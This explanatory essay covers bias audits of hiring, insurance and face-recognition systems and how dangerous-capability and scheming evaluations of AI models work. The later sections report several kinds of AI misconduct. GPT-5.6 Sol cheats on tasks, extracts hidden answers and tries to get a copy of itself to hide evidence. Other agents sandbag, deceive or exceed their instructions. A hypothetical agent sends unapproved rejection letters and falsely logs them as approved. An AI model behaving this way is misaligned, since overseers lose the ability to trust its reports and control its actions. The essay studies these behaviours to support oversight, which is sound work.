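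Poor photographs might have caused the products' errors on darker faces. Most of the lighter faces came from Europe and nearly all the darker ones from Africa, and the European photographs were generally sharper, with less varied poses. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on the 437 South Africans alone, whose photographs matched the European ones in resolution. The error rates for darker women were 23.8% for Microsoft, 36.0% for Face++ and 33.1% for IBM, and Microsoft made no errors on the other South Africans. This largely answers the concern about photo quality, although the comparison group was small, with only 91 lighter-skinned South Africans, about 27 of them women.

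"Gender Shades" doesn't claim that skin colour alone causes the errors. Darker skin may go together with face shapes, or with ways of presenting as a man or a woman, that were rare in the companies' training data. Outsiders can't check this without seeing that data. The paper predicts higher error rates on everyday photographs, which are less carefully posed and lit, but leaves that for later work. Its test on portraits also couldn't show what happened to people when police or employers used such software.

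### Comparing the groups

In hiring, auditors usually compare *selection rates*, the share of each group that gets through. The *impact ratio* is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. Suppose that software picks 200 of 1,000 men and 150 of 1,000 women for interview:

- Selection rate for men: 200 / 1,000 = 0.20
- Selection rate for women: 150 / 1,000 = 0.15
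- Impact ratio: 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75

Under the *four-fifths rule*, a rule of thumb in US hiring, a ratio below 0.80 is a sign of possible discrimination, so this software fails.

The auditor also needs to know whether chance could have produced the gap. A *z-score* divides the gap by its standard error, which is roughly the size of the gap that luck alone would typically produce:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

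p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, and p is the combined selection rate, 350 / 2,000 = 0.175. The standard error is about 0.017, so z is 0.05 / 0.017, or about 2.9. If the software treated men and women alike, a gap this large would occur by chance only about three times in a thousand. Auditors commonly treat a z-score beyond about 2 as statistically significant.

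Now suppose only 100 men and 100 women applied, and the software picked 20 men and 15 women. The impact ratio is still 0.75, but the standard error rises to about 0.054 and z falls to about 0.9. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about a third of the time. The software still fails the four-fifths rule, but the evidence of a real difference in selection rates is weak.

Very large samples cause the opposite problem. If the software picked 20,000 of 100,000 men and 19,400 of 100,000 women, the ratio would be 0.97 and z about 3.4, so the software would pass on the ratio even though the gap was almost certainly real. An auditor should therefore report both figures and state whether they count selections or rejections. In the first example, the software rejected 80% of men and 85% of women, and the ratio of those rates, 0.94, looks much less alarming than the ratio of selection rates.

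### When nobody has recorded race

To calculate an impact ratio, an auditor must know which group each person belongs to, but many companies don't collect this information. ORCAA offers to infer race and sex for clients without such records. It does this without receiving information that would identify individuals or showing the client its guess about any of them. The slides of ORCAA's *Explainable Fairness* (2022) advise auditors to make these inferences "knowing no method is perfect".

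ORCAA did this for the Department of Insurance, Securities and Banking (DISB) in Washington, DC, which wanted to know whether car insurers charged people of some races more than others. According to DISB's *Report on Market Conduct Examination*, the firm used a method called Bayesian improved first name surname geocoding. Census tables show the racial make-up of people with a given surname and of each census block, a small area such as a few streets. Bayes' theorem combines these with data on first names:

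P(race | surname, first name, block) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(first name | race) × P(block | race)

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to". The auditor calculates the right-hand side for each race and scales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose that half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white. If the person's block holds three times as large a share of the country's Black population as of its white population, the chance that the person is Black rises to 75%. If the person's first name is also twice as common among white people as among Black people, the chance falls to 60%. The formula assumes that names and addresses are unrelated among people of the same race, which is only roughly true.

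ORCAA then gave each driver the most probable label. The person in this example would count as Black, although four in ten such people are white. DISB acknowledges that the method will mislabel some people even when its probabilities are right on average.

Such mistakes matter because mixing up two groups makes them look more alike. Suppose the earlier selection rates of 0.20 and 0.15 belong to two racial groups of 1,000 people each. If the auditor puts a random 20% of each group in the other one, the rates appear to be 0.19 and 0.16 and the impact ratio 0.84. The software now passes the four-fifths rule, although its decisions are the same. Real mistakes aren't random. The method is more likely to label a Black person white if they live in a mostly white neighbourhood, and Black people who live there may differ from other Black people in income or in how companies treat them, so the errors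 could make a gap look smaller or larger than it is.

The comparison also leaves out some people. ORCAA couldn't match about 6% of the addresses to a census block. DISB's charts omit Native American, multiracial and "other" drivers, who together made up less than 1% of the data.

### Explaining the difference

A gap may have an innocent explanation. For example, men might get more interviews because the men who applied had more experience. *Explainable Fairness*, ORCAA's framework for examining such explanations, has three steps:

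1. Choose the groups to protect, such as women or members of a racial minority.
2. Choose the outcome, such as getting an interview.
3. Measure the difference and ask whether a legitimate factor explains it. If so, account for that factor and measure again.

The auditor repeats the third step until the difference is acceptable or nobody can offer another legitimate factor. A large difference that remains is a problem. O'Neil, Sargeant and Appel (2024) presented the framework in a law-review article, *Explainable Fairness in Regulatory Algorithmic Auditing*. In a talk to actuaries, O'Neil described the search for factors as a negotiation in which the company proposes a reason for the difference and the regulator accepts or rejects it (Nibbelin 2026, *Navigating Risk and Fairness in P&C Insurance with Algorithmic Auditing*).

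The Washington study followed this pattern. DISB (2024) collected data from 23 insurers for the years 2019 to 2021, and ORCAA analysed policies that covered one car and one driver. White drivers paid an average of $705 a year and Black drivers $1,031, a gap of $326. The gap fell to $295 after accounting for four factors, including the driver's age and driving record, and to $271 after accounting for the full list, which added marital status, coverage limits and several others. The factors DISB accepted therefore explained about a sixth of the original gap.

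DISB accepted a factor if an ordinary person could see why it would affect the risk of a claim, or if there was no reason to expect a strong link with race. It left harder cases, such as credit scores, to a future "balancing test". ORCAA's 2022 slides sketch such a test but leave the pass mark blank. The auditor divides the share of variation in insurers' results that the factor accounts for by the share of variation in the factor that race accounts for. If credit scores accounted for 6% of the variation in results, and race for 3% of the variation in credit scores, the answer would be 2.

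The choice of outcome mattered here too. In the slides, ORCAA had proposed judging car insurance by the *loss ratio*, which is claims paid divided by premiums collected. DISB focused on premiums, because customers notice the price and insurers' data on it were fairly complete. Where ORCAA could link claims to premiums, it found that insurers paid out 60 cents for every dollar they collected from Black drivers and 36 cents for every dollar from white drivers. White drivers therefore get the worse deal when judged by the loss ratio, although Black drivers do when judged by premiums.

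DISB argued that the extra claims don't show that Black drivers drive worse. Wealthier people can pay for some damage themselves instead of claiming, and they probably have better roads and safer parking. Insurers also use credit scores and homeowner discounts, which may account for some of the remaining gap, but DISB had no data on them. NAMIC, an association of insurance companies, replied that the method was flawed and that the study didn't support claims of unfair discrimination. More data could show which factors insurers rely on, but it couldn't settle whether premiums should follow expected claims when those claims partly reflect wealth.

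ORCAA's staff say that whether a factor is legitimate is "a question of ethics and policy, not a math problem". Their example is FICO, the credit score that US mortgage lenders use. Black and Hispanic people have lower average scores than white and Asian people. Lenders can reply that they need to know whether borrowers are creditworthy, but the score favours homeowners, because mortgage payments have long counted towards it, while rent began to count only in 2014 and only in some versions. Decades of racist lending practices kept many Black families from becoming homeowners.

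Adjusting for another factor can make a gap disappear. In 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted men to graduate study at a much higher overall rate than women. The pattern changed when researchers looked at each department separately, because women had tended to apply to departments that rejected a larger share of applicants. O'Neil told the actuaries that both findings were true. An auditor could therefore keep adding factors, even in good faith, until a gap disappears. Publishing the gap before and after the adjustments, as ORCAA did in Washington, lets readers judge each factor.

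### Reporting the result

O'Neil wants auditors to report in sentences that people without technical training can understand. Her hypothetical example is that average interest rates on student loans differed by less than one percentage point between racial groups after accounting for borrowers' credit scores. The sentence gives the outcome, the groups, the limit and the factor accounted for, so a critic can challenge any of them. The limit can be fixed, like the four-fifths rule, or relative, like the industry average.

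ORCAA leaves the remedy to experts in the field, so whether an audit holds anyone to account depends on who must act on it. In Colorado, ORCAA helped the insurance regulator implement a law against unfair discrimination. Under a draft rule there, life insurers would have to test their approvals and prices for racial differences. An insurer that found significant and substantial differences would have to investigate further and perhaps correct them. In Washington, DISB set no limit on acceptable differences and studied the insurers in aggregate, so its study didn't identify which insurers, if any, had differences that were too large.

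O'Neil compares a one-off audit to inspecting an aircraft before take-off, which is necessary but doesn't replace the cockpit instruments. Because systems and their users keep changing, she wants companies to track the most important risks continuously and decide in advance what reading would be too high. *Algorithm Audits* (2025), a set of slides for a California Assembly committee, uses the same comparison and separates readings that call for a warning from those that call for intervention.

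### Auditing a language model

Auditors have revived the résumé experiment on a much larger scale, because a language model will judge as many invented applicants as they send it. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested fourteen models released between May 2023 and April 2026, copying the design of a field experiment in which economists had sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies.

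Gao and colleagues took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and wrote four pairs of applicants for each, 24,024 pairs in all. The applicants in a pair differed only in whether their name was typically Black or typically white. The researchers told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a telephone interview. They set the models to give their most likely answer, to minimize randomness.

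GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, gave the same answer to both applicants in about 94% of pairs. In 953 pairs it chose only the white applicant, and in 443 only the Black one. The gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points among human recruiters in the field experiment. To rule out chance, Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test, which ignores the pairs with matching answers:

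χ² = (|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) ≈ 186

A result above about 3.8 would already be statistically significant.

Nine of the thirteen later models significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and the other four showed no clear difference. Two of the nine gaps stopped being significant after a correction for testing many models at once, so those two are more likely to be flukes. The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models tested favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues consider a preference in either direction unfair.

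They suggest that companies' later efforts to correct their models' behaviour reversed the bias. That is plausible, but they didn't examine how the companies trained the models, and the evidence for a reversal depends on a single old model. They also used only one set of instructions and gave the models just the employer, job title, location and date from each advertisement. An employer's own software could behave differently.

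The wording of the job advertisement, for instance, can affect the result. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six models that anyone can download and run. Advertisements in "agentic" language, which stresses qualities such as drive and dominance, lowered the scores the models gave women. "Communal" language, which stresses cooperation, partly reversed the penalty. Wording that subtly signalled exclusion lowered the scores of non-white applicants much more, with effect sizes between 0.65 and 0.76 on a scale that runs to 1. When the models played job-seekers, the non-white characters also showed less interest in jobs advertised this way.

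These results seem to conflict with those of Gao and colleagues, but the two experiments differed in more than the models they covered. The prompts in *Linguistic Triggers* explicitly stated which demographic group a person belonged to, and a further test indicated that this label was the main cause of the bias. Real résumés seldom state the applicant's race, so names are probably a more realistic signal, though a weaker one. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), a paper on audits of decisions by language models, makes the general point in its subtitle, "Instrument Effects Rival Demographic Bias". An auditor who tries only one wording can't tell how much of a gap comes from the model and how much from the test. For a particular employer, the most useful audit would use that employer's own instructions and job advertisements.

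### Whether the tool works at all

Comparing a tool's results across groups doesn't show whether the tool measures anything useful. Software that picked applicants at random would have an impact ratio close to 1, given enough applicants. In *A Silicon Valley love triangle*, Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury (2022) argue that audits of hiring software often check for bias without questioning the tool's premise. Some vendors claim their products can judge whether a candidate is trustworthy from facial expressions in a video interview. Sloane and colleagues say that such claims have largely failed scientific tests and resemble old pseudo-science that linked people's looks to their character. If the premise is false, equal scores for men and women don't make the tool fair, and checking that it works "as intended" only endorses a bad intention.

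Sloane and colleagues propose a different matrix from ORCAA's. For each tool, the auditor records its name, the stage of hiring at which employers use it, its goal, its data, how it works, what it assumes, and where that assumption came from. They used public information to fill it in for four products. Pymetrics, for example, scored applicants on how they played computer games, on the assumption that this predicts success at work. Sloane and colleagues trace this idea to the eugenicist belief that ability is innate and that tests can reveal it.

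This kind of history can help an auditor find something to check, but it can't show that a particular test fails, since an idea with an ugly past might still predict job performance. A tool that infers personality from a résumé relies on the assumption that personality is stable, so it should give the same person the same score whatever the file format. An outsider can check this by submitting the same résumés in different formats, without knowing anyone's race or seeing the software's code. Sloane and colleagues cite an audit of several hiring tools that used this approach.

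Their other criticism is that an audit of a single tool can miss bias when several tools work in sequence. One program may decide whom to invite to apply, a second may rank the résumés, and a third may score the interviews. If the first rarely contacts women, an auditor who checks only the second could find that it ranks men and women equally and miss the women who never heard about the job. Employers often combine tools like this, so Sloane and colleagues want auditors to consider each tool's place in the whole process. They also want social scientists, psychologists and historians to work alongside the lawyers and data scientists who do most audits now. They leave the question of whether their matrix reduces harm in practice to future research.

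## How a dangerous-capability evaluation is done

The harm that worries an evaluator usually hasn't happened, so the evaluator has to work backwards from an imagined disaster to something measurable now. This means deciding what a model would need to be able to do, which tasks would reveal that ability, and what score should worry people.

### From an imagined disaster to a task

Evaluators begin with a *threat model*, an account of how an AI system could lead to severe harm and what would have to happen along the way. Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* lists the three that METR used for that model in 2025:

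- **AI R&D automation:** AI does so much of a developer's research and development that its abilities grow faster than people can keep up with.
- **Rogue replication:** a model keeps copies of itself running outside human control.
- **Strategic sabotage:** a model secretly undermines the work of the people who rely on it.

Evaluators next identify an ability that the disaster would require. To automate research or keep itself running, a model would have to finish long technical jobs without help, so METR measures how long a job a model can finish. If a model can't finish a programming job that would take a person an afternoon, it is unlikely to cause either disaster, however it tends to behave.

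Testing a disaster directly would be dangerous or impossible, so evaluators use substitute tasks. Most of METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Each task is self-contained, and a computer can check the result. A long task must also be hard to divide. Repairing a complicated program, where each fix reveals another fault, is close to what METR wants. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one.

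Using a test score to judge what a model could do in real situations rests on the large assumption that it will perform similarly there. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that a model that answers 60% of a set of cybersecurity questions correctly should do about as well on other questions from the same set. Real situations don't come from that set, and a model might do much better in them, for instance by trying an approach the test ruled out.

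### Getting the model to do its best

*Elicitation* is evaluators' effort to get a model to show the most it can do. A language model on its own only produces text, so evaluators connect it to a *scaffold*, a program that gives it tools, such as a command line, and feeds the results back to it. METR tries out scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the model on a larger, separate set of test tasks, so that evaluators don't tune the scaffold to the test.

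A weak scaffold can make an evaluation badly underestimate a model. Barnett and Thiergart describe a cybersecurity test on which GPT-4 Turbo at first succeeded with only 5% of one type of software flaw. Other researchers then built a better scaffold for the same model, and it succeeded with 71% at the first attempt and 100% when allowed several attempts.

Safeguards can also hide an ability, since a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have carried out the request. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR received both the final model and a version that OpenAI called "railfree", presumably one with fewer refusals. OpenAI also let METR read the model's unedited *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts.

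### Scores and human times

METR runs each model six times on every task, roughly a thousand runs in total, because a model may succeed once and fail the next time. A program scores the runs, and then software and people look for any in which the model got a high score by illegitimate means. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

To interpret a model's score, METR compares the model with skilled humans, whereas bias auditors compare one group of people with another. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the same tasks as fast as they can, with the same instructions as the model. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours.

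METR thinks these times are probably too long, because the professionals are new to each project and someone who already knew it would finish sooner. Leaving out the people who failed has the opposite effect, since they might have needed much longer. For some tasks METR has no reliable timings and uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

### The time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, turned these scores into one number, the *50% time horizon*. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. To find it, METR fits an S-shaped *logistic curve* to the model's successes and failures, with the logarithm of task length on the horizontal axis. Each doubling of length, from one hour to two or from two to four, is then an equal step along the axis. The curve can be written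 as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × d)), with d = log₂(h / t)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and d is the number of times one must halve h to get t. The slope, k, measures how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, d is 0 and P is one half.

Take an invented model with a horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. The curve gives these chances of success:

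| Length of task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 86% |
| 1 hour | 77% |
| 2 hours | 65% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% |
| 16 hours | 23% |

An employer might care more about the length of task that the model completes four times in five. At that point the odds of success are 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1, and k × d must equal the natural logarithm of 4:

- k × d = ln 4 ≈ 1.386
- d = 1.386 / 0.6 ≈ 2.31 halvings
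- t = 4 hours / 2^2.31 ≈ 0.81 hours, or about 48 minutes

So the same model has a horizon of 4 hours or 48 minutes, depending on how reliable it has to be. The gap can be wider in practice. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports METR's first figures for Claude Opus 4.5 as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. These figures imply a slope of about 0.4. On a flatter curve, the model's success depends less on task length, so the 80% point lies further from the 50% point.

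Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a four-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works on its own for four hours. Success also varies by task, so the model doesn't have an even chance on each four-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes when METR first measured it. On tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

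The result also depends on the choice of tasks. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set to 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or longer. METR's comparison of the same models on the old and new sets shows that GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. For models since 2023, the estimated time for the horizon to double fell from 165 days to 131.

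The statistician Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for AI as the logarithm of human time rises. He found that difficulty barely changes for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, and rises almost steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. This matters most for the history of the trend and for 80% horizons, which often fall in or near the flat stretch. For the newest models' 50% horizons, the shortage of long tasks is a bigger problem, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set.

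### GPT-5.6 Sol and the problem of cheating

METR ran into another difficulty with GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often *cheated*, which for METR means that it exploited a fault in the test environment or used a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one case it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than with any public model it had tested on the same scaffold. The horizon then depended on how METR counted those runs:

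| How METR counts a run with cheating | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| As a failure, its standard method | About 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours) |
| Leaves it out | About 71 hours (95% confidence interval: 13 to 11,400 hours) |
| As a success | Over 270 hours |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure treats the model as unable to do tasks that it might have solved honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do and gives a result far outside the range that the tasks can measure. Leaving the runs out removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work, so the data hardly limit the estimate. METR also suspects that the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats, in which case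 the test causes part of the problem.

The earlier advice that auditors report a gap before and after each adjustment also applies here. By publishing all three figures, METR showed how much the result depended on one scoring rule. The 11.3-hour figure alone would have looked like an ordinary result with a wide margin of error.

Other models cheat as well. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) cites a METR finding that reviewers rejected at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. Cheating matters most at this length, where METR has the fewest tasks and the strongest models do best.

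### From a score to a judgement of risk

Many developers have adopted scaling policies that set *thresholds*, the levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards. An evaluator reports whether a model has crossed a threshold. This takes judgement as well as a comparison of scores, because policies seldom define a threshold as a number on a particular test.

METR had already concluded that small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to create risks through automated research or rogue replication, so when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later OpenAI model, it checked whether the model was a small improvement. The model's horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, in line with the trend. METR also found no change that mattered for these risks in the model's design, its training incentives, or the tools and access it would have. It judged the model a low-risk step. This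 conclusion depends on the earlier assessment, so a mistake there would carry over.

Developers use the same shortcut. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 noted that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk (the risk that a model itself acts against people's intentions). The comparison saves work, but it is weaker evidence if the newer model has a different mix of strengths or behaves differently.

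METR couldn't rely on its own measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol, so it used the long-term trend and benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. From these it concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing systems at software and research. It therefore didn't believe that the model would fully automate AI research, or that it met the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. That conclusion may well be right, but METR didn't reach it through the test it set out to run, and some of the evidence came from the developer.

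Thresholds also need to give warning, because safeguards might come too late if evaluators discovered a dangerous ability only once a model had it. Evaluators therefore look for *precursor* abilities, which they expect to appear earlier. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways this can go wrong. The gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability may be so short that a model gains both between two rounds of testing, a problem that more frequent testing would help with. Or one advance in training may produce both at once, leaving no warning however often the model is tested.

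### What METR has measured since

METR no longer relies on the time horizon alone. In September 2026, it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, with ten business days of access before the model's release. One task was a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, and another tested how well the model reasons about conceptual arguments. METR asked whether the model would now dramatically speed up Anthropic's research and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. It didn't check whether Anthropic had complied with its own thresholds or whether the model had particular alignment properties.

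METR pursued the second of those questions from inside Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits, at Anthropic's request, most of the evidence that METR's staff found most informative. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), the assessment concluded that progress at Anthropic, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI.

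On 20 November 2026 METR revised its time horizon measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), drawing on MIT Technology Review, reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Abilities that a computer can check continued to grow exponentially, but the models did worse on work that needed judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

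Companies' internal figures point to the same weakness. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. Even METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from June, would imply success on well over half of tasks that short. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, and that task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart are more than thirty times too long.

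METR had reason to expect much of this gap. It has warned that its tasks are cleaner than real work and that agents do worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. Its task times are for people new to a project, while a company's estimates are probably for its own staff. Naam's multiple also depends on a chain of estimates, since he infers the horizons of recent models from another index. Employees may hand over harder jobs as the agents improve, which would hold down the success rate. Still, for a threat model about automated research, success at real research is a more direct measure of the danger than success at well-specified programming. A long horizon on METR's tasks is a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't establish that AI can replace a research team.

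### Testing for scheming

Apollo Research asks a different question: if a model could get what it wants by deceiving people, would it? Evaluators call a tendency of this kind a *propensity*, as opposed to a capability. A typical scheming test has four parts:

1. **A goal.** The evaluators give the model something to achieve, such as doing well in a test so that a company will put it to use.
2. **A conflict.** While working, the model comes across information that its goal clashes with what its developers want.
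3. **An opportunity.** The model can serve its goal covertly, for example by leaving something out of a report or by answering badly on purpose.
4. **A reading of the transcript.** The evaluators examine what the model did and, where they can, its chain of thought, to tell a plan from a mistake.

A model may deliberately underperform on a test, which is called *sandbagging*. Suppose a model taking a maths test finds a note that the company will withhold any model that scores above 50%, and it then scores 40%. It may have failed deliberately, or it may just be bad at maths. To find out, the evaluators can give it the same questions without the note. If it scores 95% on that version, and its reasoning on the first version mentions the limit, the low score was almost certainly deliberate. Like the résumé experiments, this test changes one thing and keeps everything else the same.

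Apollo and OpenAI ran a large set of such tests in 2025. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues tested whether a training method could prevent *covert actions*, such as secretly breaking a rule or intentionally underperforming, which they used as a stand-in for scheming. The method taught models written rules against covert action and trained them to reason about those rules before acting. Across 26 evaluations with more than 180 test environments, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of cases for OpenAI's o3 model and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

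After the training, the models acted covertly about thirty times less often in situations unlike those they had trained on. But the tests didn't show that the models' aims had changed. In their reasoning, the models often mentioned that they might be in a test. Experiments indicated that this awareness reduced covert behaviour, so the researchers couldn't rule out that it accounted for part of the improvement.

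Evaluators disagree about how much such scenarios reveal. METR gave little weight to propensity benchmarks and staged demonstrations of misalignment in its Frontier Risk Report, a study of four developers' internal models (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). It relied more on incidents from real use and on cheating in its own tasks. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish, or appear to finish. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

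METR has good reason to be cautious. Someone who writes a scenario with a goal, a conflict and an easy way to cheat makes bad behaviour much more likely. A model might also treat the scenario as a story and play the part it seems to call for. Real incidents avoid this problem, but we learn only of those that somebody noticed, and nobody can rerun them with one detail changed. A staged test can identify what triggers deception, while incidents are better evidence of whether it happens in ordinary work.

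The fourth part of the test depends on the model writing out its reasoning. METR found that the most advanced models still relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, which makes that reasoning worth reading. Evaluators would lose much of this evidence if developers trained models to hide objectionable thoughts, or built models that could do more reasoning without writing it down. METR credits OpenAI for not training GPT-5.6 Sol against its chain of thought.

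### What a negative result can show

A model that completes a task has the ability, but one that fails may either lack it or need a scaffold, instructions or extra training that the evaluators haven't found. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations set a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound. The GPT-4 Turbo result supports this conclusion, since the later success came from changing the scaffold while the model stayed the same.

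A failed test can still be informative, and how informative it is depends on the elicitation. Suppose evaluators think there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. If their test would reveal the ability four times in five, a failure reduces the chance to

(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 8%

Suppose evaluators think there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. If their test would reveal the ability only one time in five, a negative result lowers that chance to about 26%, a change hardly worth reporting. To interpret a negative result, evaluators therefore need to know how likely the test was to reveal the ability if the model had it. They can get some idea by using the same methods on a model known to have the ability, though the methods may work differently on a newer model.

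The required standard also depends on the threat. Barnett and Thiergart argue that for misuse, evaluators only need to be better than attackers at drawing out a model's abilities. Evaluators may have advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training or permission to train it further. These could be enough against amateurs, provided nobody steals the model, but a hostile government might put more effort into drawing out its abilities than the evaluators did. A model acting on its own initiative is a harder case because it might use its abilities better than any evaluator can.

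A model might also hide its dangerous capabilities. In the invented maths test, the evaluators caught the underperformance because they controlled the note. A model that had learned during training that high scores lead to restrictions could underperform without a note. The evaluators could train it on the dangerous skill and see whether its performance jumped. Barnett and Thiergart think this might work where people can supply good examples, such as known software flaws. This method fails for skills no human has, because nobody can write the examples.

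*Honeypots* are another response. Evaluators put the model in a situation where it could apparently do harm unobserved, and watch what it does. Harmful behaviour is important evidence, but a model that behaves well may either be trustworthy or have recognised the test.

Awareness of being tested thus weakens negative results more than positive ones. If a model behaves badly while suspecting a test, the bad behaviour is still real, even if the setting was artificial. Good behaviour under the same suspicion shows only how the model acts when it thinks it is being watched. In the earlier calculation, the chance of detection is therefore lower for a schemer that recognises tests, which is the case evaluators most want to catch.

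In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model reasoned a good deal about the test environment. OpenAI had also told METR of incidents in which the model misbehaved, including attempts to get another copy of itself to hide the evidence. METR still found the overall picture somewhat reassuring, because the misconduct was fairly overt and OpenAI had caught it, so OpenAI would probably have noticed anything worse. METR said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

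METR has a partial answer to the objection that, on this reasoning, no behaviour would ever count as evidence of safety. Fewer incidents would be good news if outsiders could see why the number fell, for instance whether developers had removed the cause or merely trained models on the output of the monitoring system. Finding that out takes deep access to internal systems, which METR says a traditional evaluation before release can't provide.

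Apollo Research has reached a similar view. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, testified to the US Senate in 2026 that the tools for detecting misaligned AI are degrading. Apollo now argues for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with nearly the access an employee has, because tests on a finished model can miss behaviour that arises earlier in development.

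## What each method finds and misses in the same system

Suppose a supermarket chain advertises for store managers and receives 6,000 applications, half from men and half from women. An agent built on a frontier model reads the applications, ranks the candidates and writes to them. The agent may invite the top 600 to an interview on its own, but a recruiter must approve every rejection letter.

The agent invites 340 men and only 260 women. Later, when the recruiter falls behind, the agent sends 400 rejection letters without her approval and writes in its log that she approved them.

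### What the auditor and the evaluator would each notice

An auditor with access to the chain's records would soon spot the unequal ranking. The selection rates are 11.3% for men and 8.7% for women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.76, and with a z-score of about 3.4 the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. To find the cause, the auditor could submit each application twice, under a man's name and a woman's name. If both copies always got the same score, the gap would have to come from something other than the name. The agent might be marking people down for career breaks, which more of the women had taken.

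The same auditor would probably miss the unapproved letters. The records list each applicant's sex, experience and outcome. If the recruiter would have rejected those 400 people anyway, the letters leave the selection rates unchanged, and the log names her as the person who approved them. The auditor might learn what happened by interviewing her, but only if they thought to ask. This is still a failure of accountability, because the chain believes that a person checked every rejection when nobody checked these 400.

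A false log could also distort the bias audit. If the agent couldn't open 300 of the applications and recorded them as "read, unsuitable", an auditor who trusted the log would look to those applicants' qualifications to explain their low rankings.

An evaluator would have tested the underlying model, perhaps months earlier, for abilities such as breaking into networks or finishing long programming jobs. These tests can't reveal the unequal ranking. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentFairBench* that four well-known benchmarks of agents' abilities never vary the race or sex of the people involved. A model could therefore get full marks on all four and still rank women lower.

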